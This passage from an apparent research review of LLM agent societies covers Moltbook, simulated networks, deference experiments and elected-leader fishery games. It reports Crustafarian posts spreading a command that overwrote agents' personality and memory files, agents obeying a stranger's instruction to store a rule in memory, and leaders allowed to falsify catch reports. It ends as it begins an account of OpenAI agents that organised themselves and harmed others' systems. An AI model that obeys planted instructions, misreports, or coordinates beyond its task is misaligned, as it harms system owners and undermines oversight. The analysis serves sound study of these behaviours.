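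Hiding biographies barely reduced the clustering, whereas hiding labels in Del Giudice's games prevented a split entirely. This is probably because Del Giudice's agents had no opinions that could reveal their side. In this simulation, an agent's persona gives it a party, and others can recognise its side because it posts accordingly.

Language models may also exaggerate how much party affects who connects with whom. Hashemi and Macy cite earlier work in which models generated a social network without simulating any interaction. Links between members of the same party were 1.69 times as common as group sizes would predict, compared with 1.40 times among humans.

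### Personality and opinion camps

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the agents' personalities instead of their party. He ran 991 simulations, nearly all with 100 agents and more than half on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Each agent's prompt described its level of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agents posted, replied, liked and followed for 30 rounds. Every five rounds, each agent privately reported its opinion on gun control and immigration on a scale from −3 to +3.

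The table shows results for five kinds of society, each averaged over eight runs. Variance measures how spread out opinions were, and a crossing reply is one between agents on opposite sides of an issue.

| Society | Variance of opinion | Replies that crossed the divide |
|---|---|---|
| Average traits, moderate variety | 1.26 | 16.5% |
| High agreeableness | 0.80 | 5.2% |
| High neuroticism | 1.53 | 17.9% |
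| Very similar personalities | 0.49 | 4.2% |
| Very varied personalities | 1.58 | 18.3% |

Crossing replies fell by 2.4 standard deviations of the run-to-run differences in agreeable societies and by 4.0 in societies of similar agents, so both effects are large compared with the variation between runs. Agreeable agents also moved towards one side of an issue and held more extreme opinions on average than agents in the ordinary society.

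The clearest camps formed in neurotic societies. In one run that Bin Tareaf shows, a neurotic society ended up split 51 to 49 on gun control, while an agreeable society ended up at 98 to 2. But neurotic agents replied to agents in the opposing camp about as often as agents in the ordinary society did, so two opposed camps can exist without avoiding each other.

Agents also didn't tend to follow others who shared their opinions. The assortativity of opinions in the follow network averaged −0.02, and no version changed it by more than 0.024. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation did produce strong party clustering, probably because its agents had a fixed party and followed more accounts over time. Bin Tareaf's agents started in a ready-made network, had about 12 turns each, and could change their opinions.

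The feed could have created some of the separation, because it favoured posts by agents with similar opinions. When Bin Tareaf repeated ten of the experiments without that feature, 33 of 36 effects kept their direction. Changing the model mattered much more. When he compared 40 effects of individual traits between Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, the direction matched in 22 and 23 cases, little better than chance. Some of these effects were close to zero, so their direction means little, but the results for any one trait may be specific to Llama. The effect of variety appeared in one of the Qwen models but not the other.

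### Are these clusters factions?

A follow is weak evidence of a faction, because an agent gives up nothing by following an account and can follow the other side too. The Chirper records that Fadaei and colleagues used contain no unfollows, so a follow from the first week still counts a year later and doesn't show lasting loyalty.

Many of the differences between agents also came from their personas. Larooij and Törnberg gave their agents parties, so the two sides were scripted and only the strength of the sorting is a result. On Chirper, agents split into two poles by whether they felt positive or negative about humans. Hashemi and Macy trained a program to predict an agent's pole from its backstory, and it scored 80 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score only to 83. Political leanings were harder to predict,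 at 64 from the backstory and 69 with the neighbours added, which leaves more room for social influence.

None of these groups is a coalition either. The platforms have no elections, shared funds or scarce resources, so a group has nothing to win by acting together.

Bin Tareaf's count of replies in agreeable societies comes closest to showing agents taking sides, because it measures how they treated outsiders while there were still outsiders to reply to. These agents wrote 598 replies, compared with 435 in the ordinary society, but replies between agents with opposing opinions fell from 72 to 25. The number of pairs with opposing opinions fell by only 17%, from 4,892 to 4,069. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents could have replied across the divide but didn't.

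That may overstate how often agents could reply to opponents, because the totals combine gun control and immigration. Opinions on immigration generally stayed more divided. If most opposing pairs disagreed about immigration but most replies were about gun control, agents had few opponents to reply to.

Even if the agents did avoid opponents, they may just have been polite. Their prompts described them as highly agreeable, and replying to someone who disagrees about gun control often starts an argument. Siding with someone would mean joining a quarrel on their behalf. Researchers could test whether agents do this by programming one agent to insult another and recording whether those who share the victim's opinion defend the victim more often than those who don't.

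## Moltbook: communities on an agent-only network

On Chirper, a person wrote an agent's description and could then only watch. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, also told people they were there to observe, but they could tell their agents what to post at any time, and in the first few days a security hole let outsiders post as any agent on the site. Within a week, Moltbook's accounts had founded a religion, published manifestos against humanity and opened thousands of communities. Whether any of these groups were factions depends partly on how much of the posting the agents did on their own.

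### How agents and people posted

Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping start-up, built Moltbook in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. The site works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting, replying and voting in topic communities called submolts. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that lets a model use its owner's computer, email and messaging apps. A person tells their assistant to sign up, then claims it in a public post from their social media account, according to Insider.gr's *Moltbook*.

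Two text files then shape what the agent does. SOUL.md contains its personality, and SKILL.md, which Moltbook provides, explains how to use the site. SKILL.md also suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today" (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent, and Moltbook's instructions set it to four hours or more. The agent reads the feed, decides whether to write anything, and stops until the timer goes off again.

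An agent's owner could write its personality file, tell it what to post, or use its access key to post their own words with no model involved. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million access keys. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could use the open database to post as any agent. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. According to Li's summary, the database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or about 88 each.

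Few of the 1.5 million registered agents seem to have taken part. Li found that 55,932 accounts, about 4%, had written something by 10 February.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who valued the site as a registry that verifies agents and ties them to human owners. That check had failed in the site's first week. Existing customers could keep using the site temporarily.

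### Four studies of one network

Besides Li, and Hou and Ji, two other teams mapped who interacted with whom in Moltbook's first two weeks: Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), led by a different Li, in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. The four teams' descriptions of the site are hard to reconcile at first, largely because the teams defined a link differently. Reciprocity in the table is the share of links that the other agent returned.

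| Study | Data up to | What counts as a link | Agents | Reciprocity | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji | 2 February | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 17,417 | Low | A few large ones of fairly equal size |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 22,021 | 12.9% | 18 or 109, depending on the algorithm |
| Price and colleagues, comments | 8 February | Comments on posts only | 14,067 | 1.0% | 56, the largest with 1,791 agents |
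| Price and colleagues, co-posting | 8 February | Having posted in the same submolt | 9,999 | Does not apply | 79, the largest with 7,291 agents |
| Li | 10 February | Comments on posts only | 22,620 | 1.1% | Not measured on this network |

Suppose Ada writes a post, Ben comments on it, and Ada replies to his comment. If replies count, the two have a mutual tie. If only comments on posts count, Ben has a link to Ada, and she returns it only if she later comments on one of his posts. The studies with reciprocity near 1% left out replies, the easiest way to return someone's attention. The data that Li and colleagues used had 19,580 replies against 496,921 comments, but a reciprocity of 12.9% amounts to only about 13,500 mutual pairs in their network, so replies could account for most of them.

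Missing data also lowers measured reciprocity, because a researcher who sees only part of the traffic will often find one agent's comment to another but miss the comment in return. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts, although the other team's dataset already contained 122,438 four days earlier. Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of comments. He estimates reciprocity in human social networks at 20–30% and concludes that it was 23 times lower on Moltbook. The true gap was probably much smaller, but even 12.9% reciprocity is below the human range.

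Conversations were also short. In the data of Li and colleagues, the median post received two comments, and there were about four replies for every hundred comments. In Li's sample, 93.8% of comments answered a post directly.

### Communities, audiences and shifts

Hou and Ji provide the best evidence that Moltbook had groups, because they compared its modularity with that of degree-preserving random copies. They used a greedy algorithm, which merges groups to raise modularity much as Louvain does. The real network was substantially more modular than the copies, and its communities were more equal in size. So agents did not reply to each other at random, even allowing for some accounts being more popular.

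The clusters may only reflect when agents were active. Price and colleagues found that 46% of the accounts in their data posted or commented exactly once, and that the median account was active for two and a half minutes. According to Li, 86% of first contacts between two agents happened on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Agents that are active at the same time comment on the same new posts, so they would form a cluster in the reply network even without preferring one another. Rewiring the links at random removes this effect of timing, so the real network would look more modular than the rewired copies. A better null model would swap only links made in the same hour.

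Price and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm on their two networks and found a modularity of 0.65 for co-posting and 0.30 for comments, which shows how much the choice of link matters. Co-posting connects agents that posted in the same submolt, even if they never read each other. Since 88% of the agents posted in only one submolt, the communities the algorithm found were mostly the submolts themselves. It also found one giant community, because so many agents posted in the "general" submolt. In the comment network, 70% of links connected agents in different communities.

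These scores are not comparable with the usual Q because Price and colleagues set the algorithm's resolution to 2, which doubles the amount subtracted for chance and favours smaller groups. They chose this setting because the standard one produced a few very large groups. They report both scores without a null model, so it is unclear how far either exceeds chance.

The number of communities also depends on the method. Li and colleagues ran two algorithms on the same links. Label propagation, in which each agent repeatedly adopts the label most common among its neighbours, found 18 communities, and greedy modularity found 109. Neither number is therefore a count of factions.

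The two teams that counted replies reached opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues conclude that the network's features "mirror patterns observed in mature human social networks", citing its hubs, short paths and tight local clusters. Hou and Ji conclude that agent societies follow fundamentally different organising principles. Hou and Ji's conclusion has better support because they compared Moltbook with published measurements of human networks, while Li and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such comparison.

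The first team's most striking figure, clustering 670 times that of a random graph, also uses a weak baseline. Their published numbers give this figure if every pair of agents in the random graph is equally likely to be linked, which ignores the hubs. Hou and Ji still found more clustering than expected by chance after allowing for hubs, so the clustering is real, but the 670 figure greatly exaggerates it.

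The most faction-like group in any of these studies consists of 14 of the 100 best-connected agents in the co-posting network. All of them promoted a cryptocurrency called Nano, or XNO, under names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, and they posted in the same few submolts. They plausibly worked towards a common goal, but one person could have created all 14 accounts, in which case they would not be a coalition of agents.

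Li describes a clearer case of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments he had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. He attributes this to a script run by a single operator, though he also found that the comments varied more than usual, which would fit several operators.

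### Crustafarianism

The best-known institution on Moltbook was a religion called Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt. Its founding post, on 29 January, announced that the church was open and that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. Its doctrine borrows from crustaceans, which outgrow their shells, and includes the line "The shell must be shed." The metaphor suits agents that regularly lose their conversation history and keep only their files. Many of the church's posts are about memory and identity.

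A later post, "A Call to the 45", told followers to carry the "Clawspel" to other agent communities, chat servers and their owners' social networks. It advised them to look for agents asking about memory, identity or purpose, and called this "ministry" rather than marketing. It also gave a command for installing the church's software. Running the command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the church's versions, so the agent would then read the doctrine as part of its own personality.

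An agent that joins in this way loses its earlier personality file. This is a much larger step than becoming a "convert" in Altera's Minecraft towns, where an agent only had to mention spaghetti. If many agents had installed the software and urged others to do the same, that would be good evidence of a movement that spread between agents.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, looked for this kind of spread in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March. They call a text a mind virus if agents that adopt it pass it on. The search had several steps:

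1. They removed posts about one heavily spammed crypto token, which halved the collection.
2. They searched for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul", which left about 35,000 posts.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of these were trying to spread something, and picked out about 2,000 posts by some 400 accounts.
4. They looked for other posts with the same links, the same runs of ten words or a similar meaning.

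One account wrote most of the Crustafarian posts. Other agents also posted about the religion, and some continued briefly after the main account slowed down, which made Crustafarianism the most successful case the researchers found. But other accounts wrote fewer than ten posts with the installation instruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that some of the interest may have come through human owners, because the religion was also famous among people.

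The researchers counted posts, not installations, so the small number of reposts doesn't show how many agents joined. It does show that converts hardly ever recruited others by passing on the command, although the church had told them to. By Li's keyword count, the religion made up only 0.51% of the site's content before the outage and 0.18% after it, and these figures would include any posts that mocked it.

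### How much did people write?

Li used the heartbeat to find out which accounts people were steering. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, but the intervals will be uneven if a person prompts it whenever they like. For each account with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours.

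He counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% in between. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too rarely.

He then traced six viral episodes to the first account that used the relevant keywords, and compared how common each was before and after the outage:

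| Episode | Rhythm of the first account | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by SKILL.md |
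| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li therefore traces four of the six to people and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because only 15% of classified accounts were autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time.

The declines after the outage aren't decisive either. Li argues that content which needed people to maintain it disappeared when they had to reconnect their agents. But all six episodes became less common, and "my human", which he attributes to the site's own instructions, fell more than Crustafarianism did. The novelty may have been wearing off. Promotional posts also rose from 20% to 28% of the total, which would reduce the share of everything else.

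The timing measure has a more basic problem, because the heartbeat wakes an agent but leaves it to decide whether to post. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random a quarter of those times would score about 0.87 without any human involvement. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it woke. Autonomous agents could therefore easily end up in the middle category.

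The outage could also make regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts eleven times at four-hour intervals, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. Its average gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12. The ratio of the two is 1.5, so the agent counts as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the outage. This might explain why Li found only 9.2% of accounts autonomous between 30 January and 2 February, a period that includes the outage, but 47.9% between 3 and 6 February and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February.

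A regular rhythm also doesn't prove that an agent chose its own words. The median autonomous account posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time can post only six. Many of these accounts must have run on faster timers, and some may have been simple scripts that advertised a token.

Li relies on the outage to validate his categories, because neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles were significantly related to the timing. He reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, as expected if people had rushed back. Elsewhere he attributes the high autonomous share after 3 February to heartbeat agents resuming before people did. Both groups can't have come back first, and after the key reset every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. His restart date of 3 February is also doubtful,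 because 44 hours after the shutdown is 2 February, when Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts.

So the 15% and 55% figures are rough, and the autonomous share could be considerably higher. The evidence that people drove much of the viral material is stronger, because it doesn't depend on timing alone. The open database let anyone impersonate an agent. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

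Li's reading of the Crustafarian founding post is less persuasive. He argues that its absurd humour and specific numbers are signs of a human author, but language models can easily write mock scripture. The agent's owner may have typed the post, asked for a funny religion, or only given the agent a playful personality.

### Institutions or empty forms

Li and colleagues make the most ambitious claims about group life on Moltbook. They sorted 106,136 English posts by the subject of their titles and found that 31% were about consciousness and identity, 22% about code and 18% about tokens and markets. They argue that agents organised themselves into "specific enclaves", protected them by enforcing norms, and recognised one another through rituals such as announcing that they had "hatched" or adding a lobster emoji. They also describe marketplaces where agents hire one another and tools that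 agents use to check software for malicious code.

The evidence offered for enclaves is that different submolts had different topics. In the "philosophy" submolt, 73% of posts were about consciousness and identity, and in "trading", 70% were about markets. Agents would produce this result just by posting under the heading that matched their topic. Even so, 70% of all posts went to "general".

The evidence for policing and costly membership is weaker still. Li and colleagues call the lobster emoji a high-cost signal, but typing one takes an agent no effort. They describe no case of agents shunning or punishing another agent for breaking a norm. They also counted about 3.4 million upvotes against 11,197 downvotes, and a community that polices its boundaries would probably disapprove more often. Some of the shared customs, such as the phrase "my human" in SKILL.md, also came from the site.

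Price and colleagues report that a hierarchy formed within days, with many accounts commenting on the posts of a few. None of the 20 accounts that ranked highest for commenting on others were among the 20 that ranked highest for attracting comments. The accounts did take on different roles, but they could have been following instructions to comment or to post. Attracting many comments also doesn't mean that the commenters would act together for the author.

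But the same team's data also contain the simplest evidence that many submolts don't function as communities. Of the 759 submolts where they saw posts, 69% had only one agent posting, though their crawl missed many posts, so some of these may have had a few more contributors. A count of communities that includes these submolts mostly measures how easy submolts are to create.

From 4 February, a submolt for the digital dollar USDC hosted a hackathon that might have rewarded cooperation. About 3% of each day's comments went to its posts. Alliances among entrants might have increased mutual commenting, but median daily reciprocity across the site fell from 0.57% before 4 February to 0.45% after. This is a weak test because the measure covers the whole site and leaves out replies.

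The closest thing to a test of a collective rule came from a submolt called "askmoltys", where a post asked every agent to publish only in that submolt from then on, copy the full invitation into each future post, and save the rule in its memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that seven accounts, posting at the same regular intervals, wrote most of the invitations. Some other agents did as the post asked, so a stranger's instruction was enough to change what they posted. But the researchers found no sign that these agents recruited any others, and activity in the submolt soon fell when the seven accounts stopped.

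## Leaders, influencers and status

Seven accounts ran Moltbook's "askmoltys" campaign, and for a while some accounts outside the group copied their message. Reports on agent societies call such accounts leaders or influencers, but they use the same words for agents in quite different positions. An agent can attract many links, other agents can defer to it by moving their judgement towards its own, or it can hold an office with powers attached. These don't have to go together. A mayor, for example, can close a road even if nobody admires her.

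### Popular accounts on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting influencers in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. For each day except 1 February, they drew a graph in which every comment or reply links its author to the account it answers. They scored the accounts with PageRank, which gives an account a higher score when many others comment on it, especially if those others have high scores themselves. They sorted each day's accounts by score, found the largest drop between consecutive accounts, and called every account above the drop a "supernode".

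Each day had fewer than ten supernodes, and they were different accounts on different days. The top accounts' share of the total score also fell sharply after the first few days. The researchers conclude that influence on Moltbook was short-lived and that no stable core of leaders formed.

The top ten's share fell mostly because the graph grew. On 28 January it had 19 accounts, so the top ten had to hold more than half of the total score. A week later it had 23,262, and ten accounts with average scores would have held 0.04%. The number of supernodes isn't informative either, because every list has a largest drop, usually near the top. The changing names are better evidence, although the researchers don't report how many supernodes kept their place from one day to the next. Most of the site's population was also coming and going, with 19,753 accounts active on 2 February and only 7,783 on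 3 February.

Over the whole period, the most popular account was eudaemon_0, which received 4,462 comments. That is only 0.24% of all comments, but more than 90 times the average for accounts that posted. Comments were written far more unevenly than they were received, with the three busiest commenters writing about a quarter of the total. Some accounts may have looked popular because one of these three commented on their posts repeatedly.

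Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents were influenced by the posts they commented on, which is one way popular accounts could have influence. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on, and the results were much the same when the researchers replaced those posts with random ones from the same day. Upvotes had no visible effect either. Agents didn't write more of what had scored well in their last ten posts, or less of what had scored badly.

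The researchers found the same inertia when they compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents had changed little, and the rest had moved in different directions, with no general movement towards the site's average. The site's overall mix of subjects stabilised within days, while individual posts remained as varied as before. The researchers suggest that an agent's posts depend mostly on its model and initial prompt.

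This is good evidence that commenting on a post didn't change what agents wrote about next, but weaker evidence against influence in general. The method compares the overall meaning of posts, so an agent that still writes about trading but has adopted someone else's opinion of a coin would look almost unchanged. Influence may also take more than a few days. On Chirper, Hashemi and Macy found that linked agents grew more alike over a year, though they couldn't rule out that the whole site was converging.

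The researchers also asked the agents directly, in 45 posts written as a newcomer looking for must-read posts, accounts to follow or a general introduction to the community. They posted three wordings of each request in each of five submolts. Thirty posts got no reply. Of the other 15, only five drew comments that named any account or post, and most of the names were invalid. Only one post received valid recommendations, and these disagreed with one another.

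A language model asked for names would be expected to invent them if its prompt contained none. The invented answers suggest that no account was famous enough to be in the agents' notes. But only five posts got replies with names, which is a tiny sample, and the 30 posts with no replies are weak evidence. Since 81% of posts on the site got at least one comment, agents seem to have ignored the newcomer more than usual, perhaps without ever seeing the question.

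### Who speaks for agents as a group

A movement can have spokespeople without having famous accounts. Sociologists call people who turn events into a cause "frame entrepreneurs". When a court rules against a factory, for example, they present the ruling as an attack on all workers. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for such accounts among the 3,479 that posted on Moltbook between 19 April and 3 May, about ten weeks after the period Li, Li and Zhou covered.

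They had a language model code 1,706 posts, most of them about court rulings, security breaches or AI achievements. A post counted as a strong claim about agents as a group if it spoke of AI agents as "we" or an equivalent and did at least two of the following:

- claimed that agents share a situation or fate
- set agents apart from others, such as humans, regulators or AI companies
- said what agents are owed, obliged to do or threatened by

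Only 78 posts qualified. They came from 26 of the 227 authors in the analysis, and two authors wrote 44% of them. Strong claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal matters and 3.0% of ordinary posts, which looks like a community reacting to outside threats. But one author wrote 46% of the strong claims about legal matters, and the effect was no longer significant in a regression designed for rare outcomes (p = 0.11).

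Part of this concentration is ordinary for Moltbook, where a tenth of the authors wrote 78% of all posts in those two weeks. The busiest account posted every 3.4 minutes. The count of strong claims is also uncertain. When a second model re-coded 50 of them, it agreed with 19. If the second model is right, the total is closer to 30 than to 78.

There is little sign that anybody followed these posters. Posts about outside events attracted 27–60% more comments than other posts, but a strong claim about agents did not increase comments further. Cha and Kim qualify their own metaphor, noting that they have no evidence that the posters were addressing potential recruits. They add that a few busy accounts with prompts that favour talk of AI identity would produce the same data. An owner who writes "you care about the rights of AI" in a personality file could account for a large share of the site's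 apparent group feeling.

### Seniority and skill

Commenting on an account doesn't mean accepting its judgement. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) measured deference by adapting a 1972 experiment by Joseph Berger and two other sociologists. The sociologists paired Air Force enlisted men and told them one of the pair was an officer. Each man judged whether a pattern of rectangles was more black or more white, saw his partner's choice, and chose again. Men who believed their partner outranked them deferred more often, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

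In Barkett's version, two separate copies of a language model go through four steps:

1. Each rates the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
2. Each reads an introduction to its partner, which in most conditions describes the partner's credentials.
3. Each sees both ratings.
4. Each gives a final rating. The prompt calls taking the partner's view into account "both legitimate and valuable".

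A model counts as deferring if its final rating is more than 0.01 closer to its partner's first rating. Barkett used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, with about 500 pairs in each of six conditions:

| Pair | Status in the prompts | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano with itself | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
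| GPT-4.1 nano with itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Stated rank had a clear effect when both models were the same, with the junior copy giving way 35 percentage points more often than the senior one. However, the prompts came close to telling the junior copy to defer, since they named the other copy "senior expert and team leader" and stated whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot that only listed credentials, such as degrees and years of experience, the gap was 6 points and not significant (p = 0.23). Barkett concludes that the models followed instructions about whom to heed and didn't infer rank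 from social cues as people do.

This seems at odds with Del Giudice's games, where an arbitrary colour was enough to influence votes. The results may differ because Barkett's agents had a review they could judge for themselves, while Del Giudice's agents had little besides colour to help them choose whom to side with.

Barkett's other main conclusion, that ability matters more than status, doesn't follow from the table. If ability governed deference, the weaker model should have deferred more than the stronger one when the prompts made them equals, but both deferred about three times in four. Barkett instead compares GPT-3.5 Turbo's 77.9% with the 44.1% that GPT-4.1 nano showed when paired with itself. But GPT-4.1 nano's own rate also rose to 75.7% when its partner was a different model. Both rates are more likely high because two different models disagree more often than two copies of one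 model, which often give the same first rating and so have nothing to defer to.

The introductions also gave no reliable evidence of which model was more able. They didn't name the partner's model, and gave only a number and perhaps an invented CV. In the mixed pairs, calling GPT-4.1 nano the senior expert cut its deference from 75.7% to 37.1%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about as often whatever the prompts called it.

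The measure treats a change from 0.80 to 0.82 the same as a complete change of mind. Each pair also met only once, so Barkett's models could not see a partner make repeated mistakes and stop deferring to it, as a person might after seeing a senior colleague get three reviews wrong.

### Elected leaders of a fishery

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests elected leaders in the fishery that Rehm's agents governed by passing laws. Groups of 8 or 20 agents fish for up to six cycles, and a run ends early if the stock falls below 5 units. After each harvest, the remaining stock multiplies by a random number between 1 and 3, up to a limit. With average growth, eight agents can each take 6.25 units from a full lake and it will refill.

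Four members of each electing group are permanent candidates, and the rest are voters with neutral personas. Each candidate's persona gives it one of four attitudes:

- altruistic: puts the group's catch first, even at its own expense
- prosocial: wants the group to do well
- individualistic: wants a large catch for itself
- competitive: wants a large catch for itself and a small one for the others

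Every cycle, the candidates write policies, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All the agents then fish in private. Only the winner sees what everyone caught, and the winner writes a report for the discussion that follows. In some runs the prompt lets agents lie in public, so the winner can falsify the report. The leader therefore has some power over policy and information, but can't limit anyone's catch or punish anyone for it.

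Faulkner and colleagues compared electing groups with leaderless ones and with groups under one fixed leader. The table shows the share of ten runs that lasted all six cycles:

| Group | GPT-4o, 8 honest agents | GPT-4o, 8 agents allowed to lie | GPT-4.1, 20 honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed competitive leader | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 40% | 10% | 10% |
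| Fixed altruistic leader | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Elected, one candidate of each type | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Elected, mostly generous candidates | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Elected, mostly selfish candidates | 50% | 10% | 100% |

Across all 640 runs, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups that elected leaders survived more than twice as long as leaderless ones and caught 55% more fish. They also survived 35% longer than groups with fixed leaders. The researchers call this a "leadership dividend".

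Elections may have helped less than this suggests, because the groups also had different members. Leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents. In the groups with mostly generous candidates, three of the eight members had altruistic or prosocial personas, and with GPT-4o they took only 3 to 4 units each per cycle. Such a group might have survived without an election. Running the same eight agents without a vote would test this.

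The advantage of elections over fixed leaders depends on an average that includes the two selfish types of leader. With GPT-4o and honest agents, groups under a fixed competitive leader lasted only 1.1 cycles on average, and the leader alone took about 35 units per cycle, over a third of the group's catch. A fixed prosocial leader did better than the average electing group in all three settings. The researchers' explanation is that an election protects a group from being stuck with a bad leader, which helps when nobody knows in advance who is selfish.

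Voters generally avoided selfish candidates. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial and altruistic candidates won 3 to 4 votes per cycle, and competitive ones often got none. The voters' personas included no instruction to vote this way, though chatbot training probably makes cooperative policies sound better to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, since its voters often supported individualistic candidates when agents could lie.

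In groups with mostly selfish candidates, the prosocial candidate usually led the vote, but only one such group in ten survived when GPT-4o agents could lie. On average, the competitive agent took 24 units per cycle and the two individualistic agents took about 15 each. Together, these three agents took roughly 53 units, more than the 50 that the whole group could safely take.

Losing candidates also remained prominent. The researchers graphed who mentioned whom, or nominated whom to speak next, in the discussions. Competitive candidates received slightly fewer of these links than prosocial ones, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers interpret this as continued influence. The links could equally reflect criticism, because agents have good reason to mention one that overfishes.

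### Whether leadership lasts

The AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, has kept agents working together for more than a year. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents use a group chat to pursue long-term goals together, such as organising a park cleanup, and that each has its own computer with internet access. The essayist Christine Kozobarich, who followed the daily runs as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting* (2026) that the Village grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours.

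Her observations suggest that roles are more likely to lapse than to last. Each goal runs for one to three weeks, and a coordinator loses the job when the goal changes. Every 40 actions, an agent must write what it wants to keep in a file, which it shortens when the text gets too long. An agent stays treasurer only if the file still lists it in that role. But agents usually trust their files. One that runs on DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it". An agent's mistaken note that it is in charge could therefore survive for some time.

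Written records could in principle preserve an office, as they do in a human club. Kozobarich found that the agents write onboarding guides but don't point newcomers to them, and compile lessons that they later relearn from scratch. The agents can now search the Village's history, but the records still aren't part of how the group works.

Of the three kinds of leadership, only office has lasted through a whole experiment, and it lasted because the designers' code kept it going. The fishery program calls an election every cycle, Altera wrote its tax influencers' campaigns into their personas, and the sovereign in *Artificial Leviathan* kept its subjects because the rules forbade them to leave. The best evidence of leadership that others kept choosing comes from the fishery, where voters could switch sides every cycle but mostly kept backing generous candidates. Support still shifted among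 these candidates, with altruists gaining on prosocial candidates in the later cycles of the GPT-4.1 runs.

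## Agents that organised themselves on message boards in 2026

In two episodes in 2026, agents run by OpenAI organised themselves in ways nobody had designed, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. They were working on tasks rather than playing characters. In one episode, some agents came to direct hundreds of others without being elected or holding any office. The agents' joint actions harmed real systems belonging to others.

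### A board for twelve hundred agents

The better documented episode took place in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying it for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents on the message board coordinated.

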